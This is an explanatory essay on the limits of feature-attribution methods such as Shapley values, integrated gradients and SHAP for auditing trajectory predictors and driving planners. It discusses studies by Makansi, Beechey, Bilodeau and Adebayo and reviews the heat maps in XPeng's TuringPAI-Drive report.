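A hypothetical predictor has three inputs: the target car's past path, the car ahead of it, and a parked car. Without the past path, its error is 20 metres regardless of the other inputs. With the past path the error is 6 metres, and adding the car ahead reduces it to 2 metres. The parked car never changes the error. If ν is minus the error, a helpful input gets a positive value. The car ahead improves the result by 4 metres when it joins the past path alone (weight 1/6) and when it joins the past path and the parked car (weight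 1/3), so its Shapley value is 4/6 + 4/3 = 2 metres. The past path gets 16 metres and the parked car gets 0, which brings the total to the full improvement of 18 metres. Removing the car ahead from the complete scene would raise the error by 4 metres, twice its Shapley value, because that improvement also depends on the past path and the method splits it equally between the two inputs.

Makansi and colleagues point out that a user of Shapley values has to choose what to attribute and how to drop an input. They attribute accuracy, measured by either a displacement error or the negative log-likelihood, which reflects how improbable the true path was under the model.

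Their way of dropping an input is neat. Most of these predictors treat the scene as a graph, with a link from each neighbour to the target. The network computes a feature for each link and combines them, for example by averaging:

Ēᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ.

Here Eᵢⱼ is the feature for the link between target i and neighbour j, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if they are linked and 0 otherwise. Setting Aᵢⱼ to 0 removes the neighbour from both sums. Unlike blacking out a pixel, which still gives the model a black pixel as input, this puts no substitute value in the neighbour's place.

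The target's own past can't be removed this way, so Makansi and colleagues replaced it with the past of a stationary target. Lu and colleagues had avoided zero speed because it means "stopped". With a stationary baseline, the value of the past path measures how much the forecast improves when the model receives the target's real past instead. For a walking pedestrian or a moving car, almost any model's forecast will improve a lot. The large values for the past are therefore unsurprising, and the values for the neighbours are the informative part of the study.

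Makansi and colleagues summarised many scenes with a social interaction score, which averages the Shapley value of each scene's most helpful neighbour over the dataset. They also added a random person or vehicle from another time or scene, which should contribute nothing.

The score was close to zero on three standard datasets: ETH-UCY (pedestrians), the Stanford Drone Dataset or SDD (pedestrians, cyclists, cars and others on a campus) and nuScenes. On all three, the random neighbour did about as well as the real ones. On SportVU, a record of professional basketball games, real players contributed much more than random ones. In one counter-attack, the ball and three other players contributed more than the target player's own past.

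The paper shows the Shapley values only as charts, but it gives exact errors with all neighbours present and with all of them removed. Each error is the average displacement error of the best of several predicted paths. Scales differ between datasets, so only the two figures within a cell can be compared.

| Predictor | ETH-UCY: with / without | SDD: with / without | nuScenes: with / without | SportVU: with / without |
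|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.45 / 0.45 | – | – | – |
| PECNet | – | 9.29 / 9.28 | – | 7.95 / 9.78 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.30 / 0.31 | 1.35 / 1.35 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 4.86 / 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 / 0.30 | 1.39 / 1.39 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 4.78 / 7.49 |

Trajectron++Edge is the researchers' own variant, which gives every neighbour a separate link. On the basketball dataset, removing the neighbours raised its error by 57 per cent. On nuScenes, the only one of the four datasets that was collected for automated driving, its error was the same to two decimal places with or without them. The log-likelihood results are nearly the same, except that Social-STGCNN scored slightly better with neighbours (−1.05) than without (−0.95), where lower is better.

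Makansi and colleagues conclude that these predictors can learn interactions but don't do so on the standard datasets. To check that the result doesn't depend on cutting links, they also replaced basketball players with random players from other games, instead of removing them, and reached the same conclusions.

Their stronger statement, that the models are "unable to reason about interactions" on these datasets, claims slightly more than average errors can show. If information about a neighbour cuts the error by 1 metre in one scene out of 500 and has no effect in the rest, the average improvement is 2 millimetres, which disappears in rounding even though that scene could be the one that matters for road safety.

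### Accuracy and the plan are different questions

Suppose a predictor with no information about neighbours forecasts that a car will travel 30 metres in the next two seconds. When also given data on a braking car ahead, it forecasts 20 metres. An attribution of the forecast would assign −10 metres to the braking car regardless of how far the first car then travels, but an attribution of the forecast's accuracy would depend on that distance.

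| Distance the car really travels | Error without the neighbour | Error with the neighbour | Neighbour's contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 m | +10 m |
| 25 m | 5 m | 5 m | 0 |
| 30 m | 0 m | 10 m | −10 m |

A contribution of zero can therefore mean that the neighbour has no effect on the model's prediction, or that it changes the prediction a lot without making it more accurate. The first is more likely for the models that Makansi and colleagues tested. Their score uses the most helpful neighbour in each scene, so frequent large changes would usually have raised it above zero.

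Newer predictors seem to behave differently. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, computed Shapley values for individual neighbours in models trained on nuScenes and Waymo data. A few neighbours made the forecasts more accurate and many made them less accurate, and these effects nearly cancelled out, so the models reacted to their neighbours a good deal but benefited little. In a test of one model on nuScenes, the harmful neighbours reduced accuracy more on held-out scenes than on training scenes, which suggests that the model had overfitted to irrelevant neighbours.

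Jost and colleagues also found that how a model uses neighbouring agents varies between training runs. A safety auditor would have to repeat the analysis for every retrained version of a planner, even if its design and its average error stayed the same.

Attributing a model's accuracy requires a true trajectory to compare with its output. For a predictor, recordings show where the other car went. For a planner, the reference is usually the path a human driver took, so an attribution of accuracy, like an open-loop score, counts a different but equally safe path as a mistake. Once the planner itself is driving, nobody knows what path a human would have taken.

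An attribution of accuracy can even rank a dangerous input among the most helpful. In the brake-light example, the dashboard light would rank this high because it makes the planner's output more accurate on recorded drives. An attribution of the planned braking would also give the light a large share, but that share wouldn't be a measure of benefit. An auditor looking for causal confusion needs to attribute the plan.

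Attributing accuracy is still useful for assessing which inputs are worth including in a model, as Makansi and colleagues did, but it can't explain why a vehicle did what it did.

### The same right turn, explained in two ways

The other choice, how to drop an input, can change the attribution even when the target is a single probability. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) shows this with an automated vehicle that navigates by road signs. Each sign gives the direction and distance to the destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. An attribution method has to determine how much of that decision is due to the direction and how much to the distance.

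The example has two versions of the vehicle, A and B. Both turn right when they can read the whole sign. They differ only in what they do when part of it is missing.

| Probability of turning right with | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two inputs, the Shapley value of the direction is the average of its effect when added to nothing and its effect when added to the distance. For A, this is ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5, and the distance gets 0. For B, it is ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25, and the distance also gets 0.25.

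An observer at this junction could never tell A from B, because the sign always shows both pieces of information. Their attributions differ entirely because of how they behave in situations that don't arise there. A real neural network usually has no defined behaviour for a missing distance, because its distance input always receives some number. The analyst therefore has to choose a number to stand for "missing".

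Beechey and colleagues reject replacing unknown inputs with a placeholder value, because a network that wasn't trained on the placeholder won't necessarily treat it as missing information. They also reject training new agents on fewer inputs, because this would explain those agents instead of the original one. They instead average the original agent's behaviour over all the situations it normally encounters that match the known inputs. If only "10 miles" is known, the result is the vehicle's average behaviour at signs that read "10 miles". They prove that, of all the rules that use only the known inputs, this one has the lowest mean squared error relative to the original agent's action probabilities.

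This approach can give credit to inputs the network never uses, which is a drawback for safety work. If every sign that says 10 miles also points right, the distance receives credit even if the network ignores it. Likewise, the dashboard light could receive credit even if the planner ignores it, because the light carries information about when the planner brakes. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that a sound planner is causally confused. Filling in missing inputs with values drawn independently of the known ones guarantees that an unused input receives zero credit, but it creates impossible combinations, such as a brake light that is on while the car accelerates. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and their framework allows either option.

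The junction is another example of why the choice of target matters. The routes to the right and left are equally long, so the direction on the sign determines which way the vehicle turns but has no effect on how far it travels. Beechey and colleagues treat behaviour and outcomes as separate things to explain and criticise earlier work for mixing them up.

### Heat maps for a planner in customers' cars

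These questions also apply to TuringPAI-Drive, a commercial planner from XPeng. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning a network trained on images and text with an added part that outputs a path. It takes four consecutive frames from each of seven cameras, and XPeng trained it on about 298,000 hours of its own driving data. XPeng has been sending this version of its software to some cars with its own chips since September 2026. The first cars with two of Nvidia's older Orin-X chips are due to receive it in December and the rest in early 2027, according to *小鹏汽车：今年12月第二代VLA适配双Orin-X车型* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

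To run on such a chip, the planner has to compress what the cameras record. The compressed version passes on about 7 to 8 per cent as many visual items as the full version. XPeng compared the two versions to see whether the compression loses anything important. Their average and final path errors differ by at most 1.2 per cent, and in simulation 0.263 per cent of frames have a collision failure with compression, compared with 0.258 per cent without.

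XPeng added IG heat maps to these figures because the two versions could make similar errors while using different visual information. It computed an attribution for each pixel "with respect to the planned trajectory" and drew maps of the latest frame from all seven cameras. The main text shows a left turn by day and another at night, and an appendix adds five scenes, including a car cutting in and heavy traffic on a bridge.

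By day, the maps for both versions highlight the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. At night, they highlight the traffic light and the rear wheel or tail lights of the car in front. The maps for the compressed version are generally more concentrated around such objects, with less attribution on sky, buildings and plants. In one view, the compressed version's map also highlights a pedestrian or cyclist who is less apparent in the other map.

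The report calls its analysis qualitative and limits it to "the cases we examined". It notes that the pattern varies between cameras and says only that the extra highlight "may indicate" an additional cue. Publicity for the system makes a stronger claim. Sia (2026), citing a company post, writes in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* that the compression helps the model to prioritise traffic lights, pedestrians, lane markings and nearby vehicles over details such as the sky. The heat maps are the closest thing to evidence for this in the report, and they cover seven selected scenes.

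The larger problem is that neither the main text nor the appendix states the baseline, the scalar target or the number of steps, or reports a test of faithfulness. The appendix on attribution is one figure with its caption.

### Holding the maps against a checklist

The table compares XPeng's report with the ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026.

| Checklist item | XPeng's report |
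|---|---|
| Model, training and scalar output | Model and training described; scalar output not stated |
| What counts as an input, and how the map was drawn | Pixels; treatment of signs, scaling and smoothing not stated |
| Baseline | Not stated |
| What "absent" means | Not stated |
| Path and number of steps | Straight line, in the general description of IG; steps not stated |
| Which axioms hold | Not stated |
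| Approximation error and randomness | Not stated |
| Sanity check | None reported |
| Faithfulness and stability measures | None reported |
| Known failure modes that may apply | None named, though the wording is cautious |

Some of these gaps are minor. Anyone familiar with IG can look up its axioms. Others affect what the pictures can mean.

The baseline matters most in the night scene, where XPeng notes weak responses in the dark surroundings. If the baseline was a black image, IG would give dark pixels almost no attribution whatever the planner had learned, so bright tail lights and traffic lights would stand out. The same map would be better evidence about the planner if the baseline was a blurred image. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zeros baseline "almost always wrong" for images.

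The meaning of a highlight on the car ahead or the cyclist depends on the scalar target. If XPeng attributed the distance travelled, a highlight on the car ahead might mean that the car affects the planned speed. If it attributed the sideways position, a highlight on the cyclist might mean that the planner is leaving the cyclist more room. If it added up all the coordinates, effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out, as the effects of the van and the cones do in the total.

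How the maps are drawn matters to the claim that the compressed version's maps are more concentrated. If each map is scaled to its own brightest pixel, a single extreme value can make one look more concentrated than another. Lu and colleagues guarded against this by scaling their colours to the 99th percentile.

XPeng also cites a well-known paper on sanity checks for heat maps, which tests whether a map changes when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. XPeng does not report running such a check.

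Sarpong and Commey describe their checklist as only a proposal, and it appeared just four months before XPeng's report. XPeng uses the maps to compare two versions of one model and doesn't present them as proof that the planner is safe. If it used the same settings for both versions, the unstated choices can't entirely account for the differences between them. Many academic papers leave similar gaps. Lu and colleagues, for example, explain their target and baseline well but don't give a number of steps either.

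One paragraph is enough to fill the gaps, as Sarpong and Commey's worked example for IG on an image classifier shows. It specifies a blurred baseline, 200 steps, an integration error below 1 per cent, a passed sanity check, and one score each for stability and faithfulness, which is enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculation.

However, the checklist has no pass mark, and it accepts almost any target that the study names, including a model's loss. A developer could complete all ten items and still have a map that is unfaithful or explains the wrong target. XPeng wanted to know whether compression loses important cues, and its engineers could test this more directly by editing the cyclist out of the camera images, running both versions of the model again, and comparing how many metres each planned path moves.

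## A theorem on what integrated gradients and SHAP cannot show

Even an engineer who can reproduce XPeng's heat maps exactly from a completed checklist could not safely infer from them what the planner would do if the cyclist were a little closer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that nobody can rely on IG or SHAP to do better than guessing at this kind of inference without knowing more about the model. The proof covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, two of the properties originally used to argue for IG.

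### Three braking rules

Three simple planners set the brakes from the closing speed v alone.

- The steady rule brakes at 0.6v.
- The peaked rule brakes at v up to 8 m/s, and at 16 − v beyond that.
- The bent rule is the same as the steady rule from 8 m/s upward. Below 8 m/s, its braking rises in a straight line from 2 m/s² at v = 0 to 4.8 m/s² at v = 8.

The vehicle is closing on the car ahead at 10 m/s, and the baseline is a closing speed of 0.

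| Rule | Braking at v = 0 | Braking at v = 10 | Braking at v = 11 | IG for closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 6 | 6.6 | 6 |
| Peaked | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Bent | 2 | 6 | 6.6 | 4 |

With only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the braking at 10 m/s minus the braking at 0 m/s. SHAP gives the same values if it uses the same baseline.

The steady and peaked rules both get an attribution of 6, but if the vehicle closes slightly faster, the steady rule brakes harder and the peaked rule brakes more gently. At 16 m/s the peaked rule doesn't brake at all. An auditor who took +6 to mean that more closing speed produces more braking would be right about the steady rule but dangerously wrong about the peaked rule. Conversely, the bent rule behaves exactly like the steady rule at every speed from 8 m/s upward, yet its attribution is 4 instead of 6.

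### The theorem as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user must choose between two accounts of how the model behaves near the input, using only the attribution. For example, the user might have to decide whether, between 8 and 12 m/s, a higher closing speed makes the planner brake harder or more gently.

Suppose the auditor is looking for the second, dangerous behaviour. Sensitivity is the probability that the test indicates the dangerous behaviour when the planner has it, and specificity is the probability that the test indicates the safe behaviour when the planner has that one instead. These are the definitions used for medical tests, except that each probability is the lowest over all the models that fit the account.

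An auditor could ignore the attribution and report "more gently" with a fixed probability p. This has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. A useful test has to do better than that. But a test based on IG receives the number 6 from both the steady and the peaked rule, so it must report "more gently" with the same probability q for each. Its sensitivity is then at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q. The theorem extends this to models with many inputs and to any test that uses a complete and linear attribution:

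sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine a given behaviour near the input with very different behaviour elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions and ordinary neural networks are both rich enough. If the auditor knew that the braking was a fixed multiple of v, the class would be too small, and an attribution of 6 would identify the function, because only 0.6v fits.

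The other assumption is that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question or, for methods that average over many baselines, that enough of them do. With a baseline of 9 m/s, the steady rule gets +0.6 and the peaked rule gets −1, so the sign distinguishes them.

This limitation follows from completeness and linearity. Take any planner with any number of inputs, and add a correction that depends only on closing speed, equals some amount c at v = 0, and is zero from v = 8 onward. The planner's behaviour around 10 m/s stays the same. Completeness gives the correction a total attribution of 0 − c, and IG and SHAP assign all of it to closing speed because they give unused inputs nothing. Linearity adds this to the planner's existing attributions, so closing speed's attribution falls by c and the others don't change. The bent rule is the steady rule with c = 2. Since c can be any number,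 positive or negative, any attribution to closing speed is compatible with any behaviour near the input.

### Detecting cues that should not matter

A corollary applies the theorem to spurious features, which are inputs that should be irrelevant but influence the model. Suppose a planner adjusts its braking according to camera glare, measured on a scale from 0 to 10. The current glare is 5, and the baseline is 0. As glare rises from 0 to 4, the adjustment falls from 0 to −1 m/s². It then rises by 1 m/s² per unit of glare, returning to 0 when glare reaches 5. IG gives glare an attribution of zero, so an auditor might clear the planner, even though one more unit of glare would add 1 m/s² of braking.

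The reverse error is more debatable. If the adjustment rises to 2 m/s² as glare reaches 3 and then stays there, IG attributes +2 to glare, although small changes in glare around 5 have no effect. This is a false alarm under the corollary, which concerns behaviour near the input. Someone who wanted to know whether glare affected the braking at all would call the +2 correct.

The same corollary covers recourse, or advice on what to change to get a different output. A rejected loan applicant might take a negative attribution for the number of bank accounts as advice to close one, but doing so could raise or lower the model's output.

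### Worst cases and trained networks

One could object that the theorem concerns the worst model anyone could construct, and that nobody would knowingly release the peaked rule. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that training may add structure that makes attributions more informative, so they also tested real networks.

To use an attribution as a test for a behaviour, an auditor has to choose a cut-off above which it counts as a sign of that behaviour. Each cut-off gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity, and Bilodeau and colleagues plotted these pairs as curves. The curves for IG and SHAP were often close to the line for random guessing. The paper gives only the curves, without AUROC figures, so it is difficult to say how much the methods beat guessing in the better cases.

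Other evidence from trained networks is also discouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on planted signals, then tested whether explanations would reveal those signals to a user who didn't know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially for signals such as background blur that aren't visible as objects. Attributions also sometimes indicated reliance on a planted signal in models that did not use it. The Atari agents' hint pixels were easier to detect because they sat in one place on the screen, where a bright patch was hard to miss.

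The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that a method that misleads in some scenarios may still do more good than harm. It notes that SHAP behaves sensibly on simple models. In an additive model, where each input contributes separately to the output, plotting an input's SHAP values for many data points traces that input's true effect. The post acknowledges that interpretation is harder when inputs interact. In a planner they interact all the time. For example, whether a given gap requires braking depends on the closing speed. Whether the benefits outweigh the harm also depends on the use, because a wrong hint does much less harm in debugging than in an approval decision.

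### When the model is known to be simple

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some behavior on other inputs that the model's output alone does not rule out. Gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can have any slope at one point and a different slope immediately afterward. Knowing a limit on how steep the function can be does not help by itself. Gradients become informative once the user also knows a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

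Similarly, for decision trees, which split the data by a series of yes-or-no questions, SHAP is informative if the tree's depth has a known limit and uninformative if the tree may be arbitrarily deep. SHAP can be uninformative even for additive models when their components are trees of unlimited depth. The curves in the blog post look reassuring because the plotted models are smooth, so a reader can guess what happens between the points.

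Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem in this framework, because a sufficiently flexible model can match any finite number of them and still behave arbitrarily elsewhere. The framework's standard is strict, since it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave high-probability arguments to future work. Their results also cover only tabular data, so they apply better to an object-level planner, whose input is a list of cars and speeds, than to one that uses camera images.

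For smooth models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, give a formula for the gap between an attribution and local behaviour. If a method is complete and linear and gives unused inputs zero, its attributions equal

gradient × (input − baseline) + remainder.

The steady rule's gradient at 10 m/s is 0.6, so the first term is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the remainder is zero. The peaked rule's gradient is −1, so the first term is −10 and the remainder must be +16 for the total to be 6. The −10 contains almost everything an auditor would want to know about the peaked rule, but adding the remainder hides it.

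Under a further continuity condition, the size of the remainder is at most L × d × M / 2, where d is the number of inputs, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L measures how strongly the attributions react to a change in the model. The peaked rule has a sharp corner, so the bound applies only to a smoothed version of it. If the bound were small, an auditor could use IG to describe the model's behaviour on nearby inputs, but plain gradients would serve nearly as well. With thousands of pixels, though, d alone makes the bound very loose, and the greatest curvature of a large planner is hard to determine.

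One more encouraging result concerns whether a planner uses an input anywhere, not just in one scene. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, first show that the usual approach can fail by constructing a function that clearly depends on an input whose SHAP value is zero at every point where data occur. This is possible because SHAP also evaluates the function on combinations of inputs that never occur, and the function's values there can cancel out the input's effect.

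Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table independently before computing SHAP, so that the calculation covers all those combinations. If the average size of an input's SHAP values is then small, removing the input has little effect on the model's output. A large average doesn't show that the model relies on the input in real driving, because it could come entirely from combinations that never occur on the road.

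*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when inputs are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. No ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models can rely on these inputs to different degrees, and the top-ranked input changed in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Each ranking may still be correct for its own model.

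### Gradients and contrasts with the baseline

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients work for very small changes, where IG and SHAP still fail. At 10 m/s, the gradients of the steady and peaked rules are +0.6 and −1, which correctly predict how each rule's output changes at 10.1 m/s.

How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect accurately depends on the model. On the peaked rule, the gradient predicts braking of 9 m/s² at a closing speed of 7 m/s, but the rule gives 7 m/s². Sarpong and Commey warn that gradients in deep networks can fluctuate so rapidly between inputs that they resemble noise, and that this worsens with depth. A gradient might then be accurate only for changes smaller than the error of the vehicle's own sensors.

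Defenders of IG and SHAP can also reply that the theorem concerns a question these methods were never meant to answer. An attribution of 6 correctly answers "Why is the planner braking at 6 and not at 0, as it would if it weren't closing on anything?" for both the steady and the peaked rule. An investigator who only wants to know that can ignore how the two rules differ at 11 m/s. This is consistent with the theorem, but people usually also want to know what the vehicle will do next time.

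The contrast also has to be one that somebody might ask about. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* notes that SHAP often compares an output with the model's average output, which may not occur in any real situation. For example, a planner that passes obstacles on the left as often as on the right has an average sideways shift of zero, which would take the car into the obstacle. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) proposes comparing an input with similar inputs that received a different output. This also brings the baseline closer to the input, which weakens one of the theorem's assumptions.

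### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the behaviour in question precisely and then running the model on inputs near the actual one. A single run at 11 m/s distinguishes the steady rule from the peaked one, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may vary together.

The number of random runs needed to find an effect grows quickly with the number of inputs it depends on. If an effect shows up at 40 per cent of nearby speeds, the chance that five random runs all miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If it shows up only when 10 inputs are each in the right 40 per cent of their range, a random run finds it about once in 9,500 tries, and a tester needs about 22,000 runs for a 90 per cent chance of finding it. An auditor can therefore save many runs by asking whether the closing speed or the cyclist changes the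 plan, instead of whether anything at all might change it.

Günther and colleagues show that if a model could be arbitrarily complex, directly running it on one changed input and getting a different output is as uninformative as a gradient, because the model may behave differently at nearby inputs. A limit on how fast the output can change makes the result informative about those inputs. For example, if the braking can't change by more than 1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of closing speed, a result of 5 m/s² at 11 m/s guarantees between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s² from 10.5 to 11.5 m/s.

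An auditor can still use a complete and linear attribution to account for the difference in the planner's output between a scene and a stated baseline, and to decide what to test. But the auditor can't conclude from a zero score for glare that the planner ignores glare, or from a high score for closing speed that the vehicle will brake harder when it closes faster. Either conclusion requires a proven limit on how abruptly the planner's output can change as its inputs change, or runs of the planner with the relevant input changed.

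## Attribution maps that change while the decision stays the same

Two planners with the same attribution can brake differently after a small change in the scene. A network can also give the same answer for two nearly identical pictures while its attribution maps for them differ. An investigator with a map of only one picture can't tell how much of it would stay the same under a slightly different camera exposure. Researchers have measured this instability since 2017, mostly on networks that classify photographs. At about the same time, others tested the more basic question of whether a map depends at all on what the network has learned.

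### Maps from scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In their largest network, the photograph classifier Inception v3, they replaced the weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back towards the image, and compared the map at each stage with the original. A map that is useful for debugging should change a great deal, because the scrambled network no longer recognises anything.

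In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many of the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

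The result for integrated gradients (IG) depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions stayed similar. When they kept the plus and minus signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. (A rank correlation is 1 for two identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones.)

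The difference arises because IG, with a black baseline, multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's brightness. Suppose a lane marking has a brightness of 0.9 and the asphalt 0.1. If their average gradients are +2 and −3, their attributions are +1.8 and −0.3. If scrambling the network changes the gradients to −1 and +2, the attributions become −0.9 and +0.2. A heat map that shows only the size of each attribution highlights the lane marking both times, although its effect on the output has reversed.

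### What the randomisation test can show

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to an earlier version of this work in *A Note about*. Both helped invent IG and so had a stake in the answer, but their argument is easy to check. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical picture are black. IG with a black baseline gives all of these pixels zero for any network, and two lists that share so many zeros correlate strongly even if their other entries are random. When they excluded the black pixels, the unsigned correlation fell to about 0.4. They got the same correlation between the results of multiplying one picture by two sets of random numbers.

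They didn't claim to have shown that IG is trustworthy, and they agreed that people looking at the maps can easily miss information in the signed numbers. XPeng's heat maps may have this problem, because the company doesn't state how it handled positive and negative values.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also attributes IG's failure on images to the multiplication. An engineer could leave it out and map only the average gradients, but the attributions would no longer add up to the change in output.

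The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, and its maps highlighted the right object. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, a good map and a bad one may trace much the same outline.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) go further in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, arguing that nobody should rank methods by this test. A method that draws random noise would score excellently, since two noise maps don't resemble each other. Scrambling only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, and if those don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can depend on it. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark before and after the scrambling.

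Binder and colleagues also covered parts of photographs with blurred patches and checked how well each method predicted the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, the opposite of its result in the randomisation test.

The test is still worth running on a planner, with the signs of the attributions kept, because it can catch a map that doesn't depend on the network at all. Passing it is weak evidence, since noise also passes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted both of the original tests to networks that locate objects in images, a task closer to what a camera-based planner has to do.

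### Changes too small to see

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and altered the pixels of 512 photographs it had classified correctly. The changes were too small for a person to see, and the network still gave each photograph the same label. They then compared the maps from plain gradients, DeepLIFT and IG before and after the changes.

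Even random noise changed the maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8, on what is normally a scale from 0 to 255, less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This was true of all three methods. For an image of about 50,000 pixels, chance would give an overlap of 2 per cent.

Changes designed to alter the map disrupted it more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it, and the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. Such changes worked against all three methods, although IG was generally the hardest to manipulate. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) reviews studies showing that a developer could also shape a model to produce reassuring maps.

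Random noise would change the look of the maps less than the 30 per cent figure suggests. An appendix reports that the noise hardly changed their overall shape, although small pockets within them shifted. The maps are therefore more reliable for checking whether the highlight is on the truck than for checking which part of the truck it is on.

### A correct map of an unstable gradient

A gradient describes the network's sensitivity at one exact input, so if that sensitivity differs between two nearly identical pictures, their attribution maps should differ too. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore don't blame the attribution methods when the maps change.

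The braking rule from earlier, min(6, max(0, v − 0.2g)), behaves like this. In this example, the vehicle is closing at 10 m/s and its camera takes 20 frames a second, so the gap shrinks by half a metre between frames. The IG values use the nearly empty road (0, 100) as the baseline.

| | Frame 1: gap 20.2 m | Frame 2: gap 19.7 m |
|---|---|---|
| Braking (m/s²) | 5.96 | 6 |
| Gradient for speed | 1 | 0 |
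| Gradient for gap | −0.2 | 0 |
| IG for speed | +2.30 | +2.30 |
| IG for gap | +3.66 | +3.70 |

Braking rises by less than 1 per cent between the two frames, but both gradients drop to zero because the brakes have reached their limit. The gradients are correct in both frames. Integrated gradients (IG) barely changes because it averages gradients over the whole line from the baseline to the input, and most of that line is the same for both frames.

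This defence clears the method of error, but if a map is accurate only for one exact picture, an investigator can't use it to describe how the planner treats cyclists, or even how it treated this cyclist a twentieth of a second later.

An unstable map is also not a reliable sign of an unstable decision. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the changes to an image that most alter its attribution map are often quite different from those that would alter its predicted label.

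### Smoother maps and what they cost

One remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the attribution maps of many noisy copies of the image so that random fluctuations partly cancel out. Other methods use a single image but change the path from the baseline to that image.

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) traced part of the noise in IG's maps to the straight path it follows from the baseline to the input. In one of their examples, the output barely changed after about the first third of the path, but the gradients stayed large to the end. These later gradients resemble each other from step to step, so they add up instead of cancelling out as they should, and pixels that contribute nothing to the output receive attribution.

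Guided IG therefore determines its path as it goes. At each step it changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients, such as the lowest 10 per cent, and leaves the others for later.

On the braking rule, with v = 10, g = 10 and the nearly empty road as the baseline, Guided IG, which always moves the input with the smaller gradient, gives the speed +0.86 and the gap +5.14. Ordinary IG gives +2.14 and +3.86. Recording the gap in tens of metres makes its gradient the larger of the two and changes the Guided IG attributions to +2.86 for the speed and +3.14 for the gap. The choice of units would therefore matter for an object-level planner whose inputs mix distances, speeds and angles, though it doesn't matter for images, whose pixels all share one unit.

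*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses another integration path, which adds an image's large shapes first and its fine texture last. It warns that a path can be optimal by its own criterion without making the attributions faithful.

The most thorough recent attempt is *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. It attributes the instability to irregular gradients, which ordinary training does nothing to smooth. Its method, ERIG, measures how much the output changes at each step along the straight line and divides that change among the inputs with the weights

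wᵢ = exp(gᵢ² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ² / τ).

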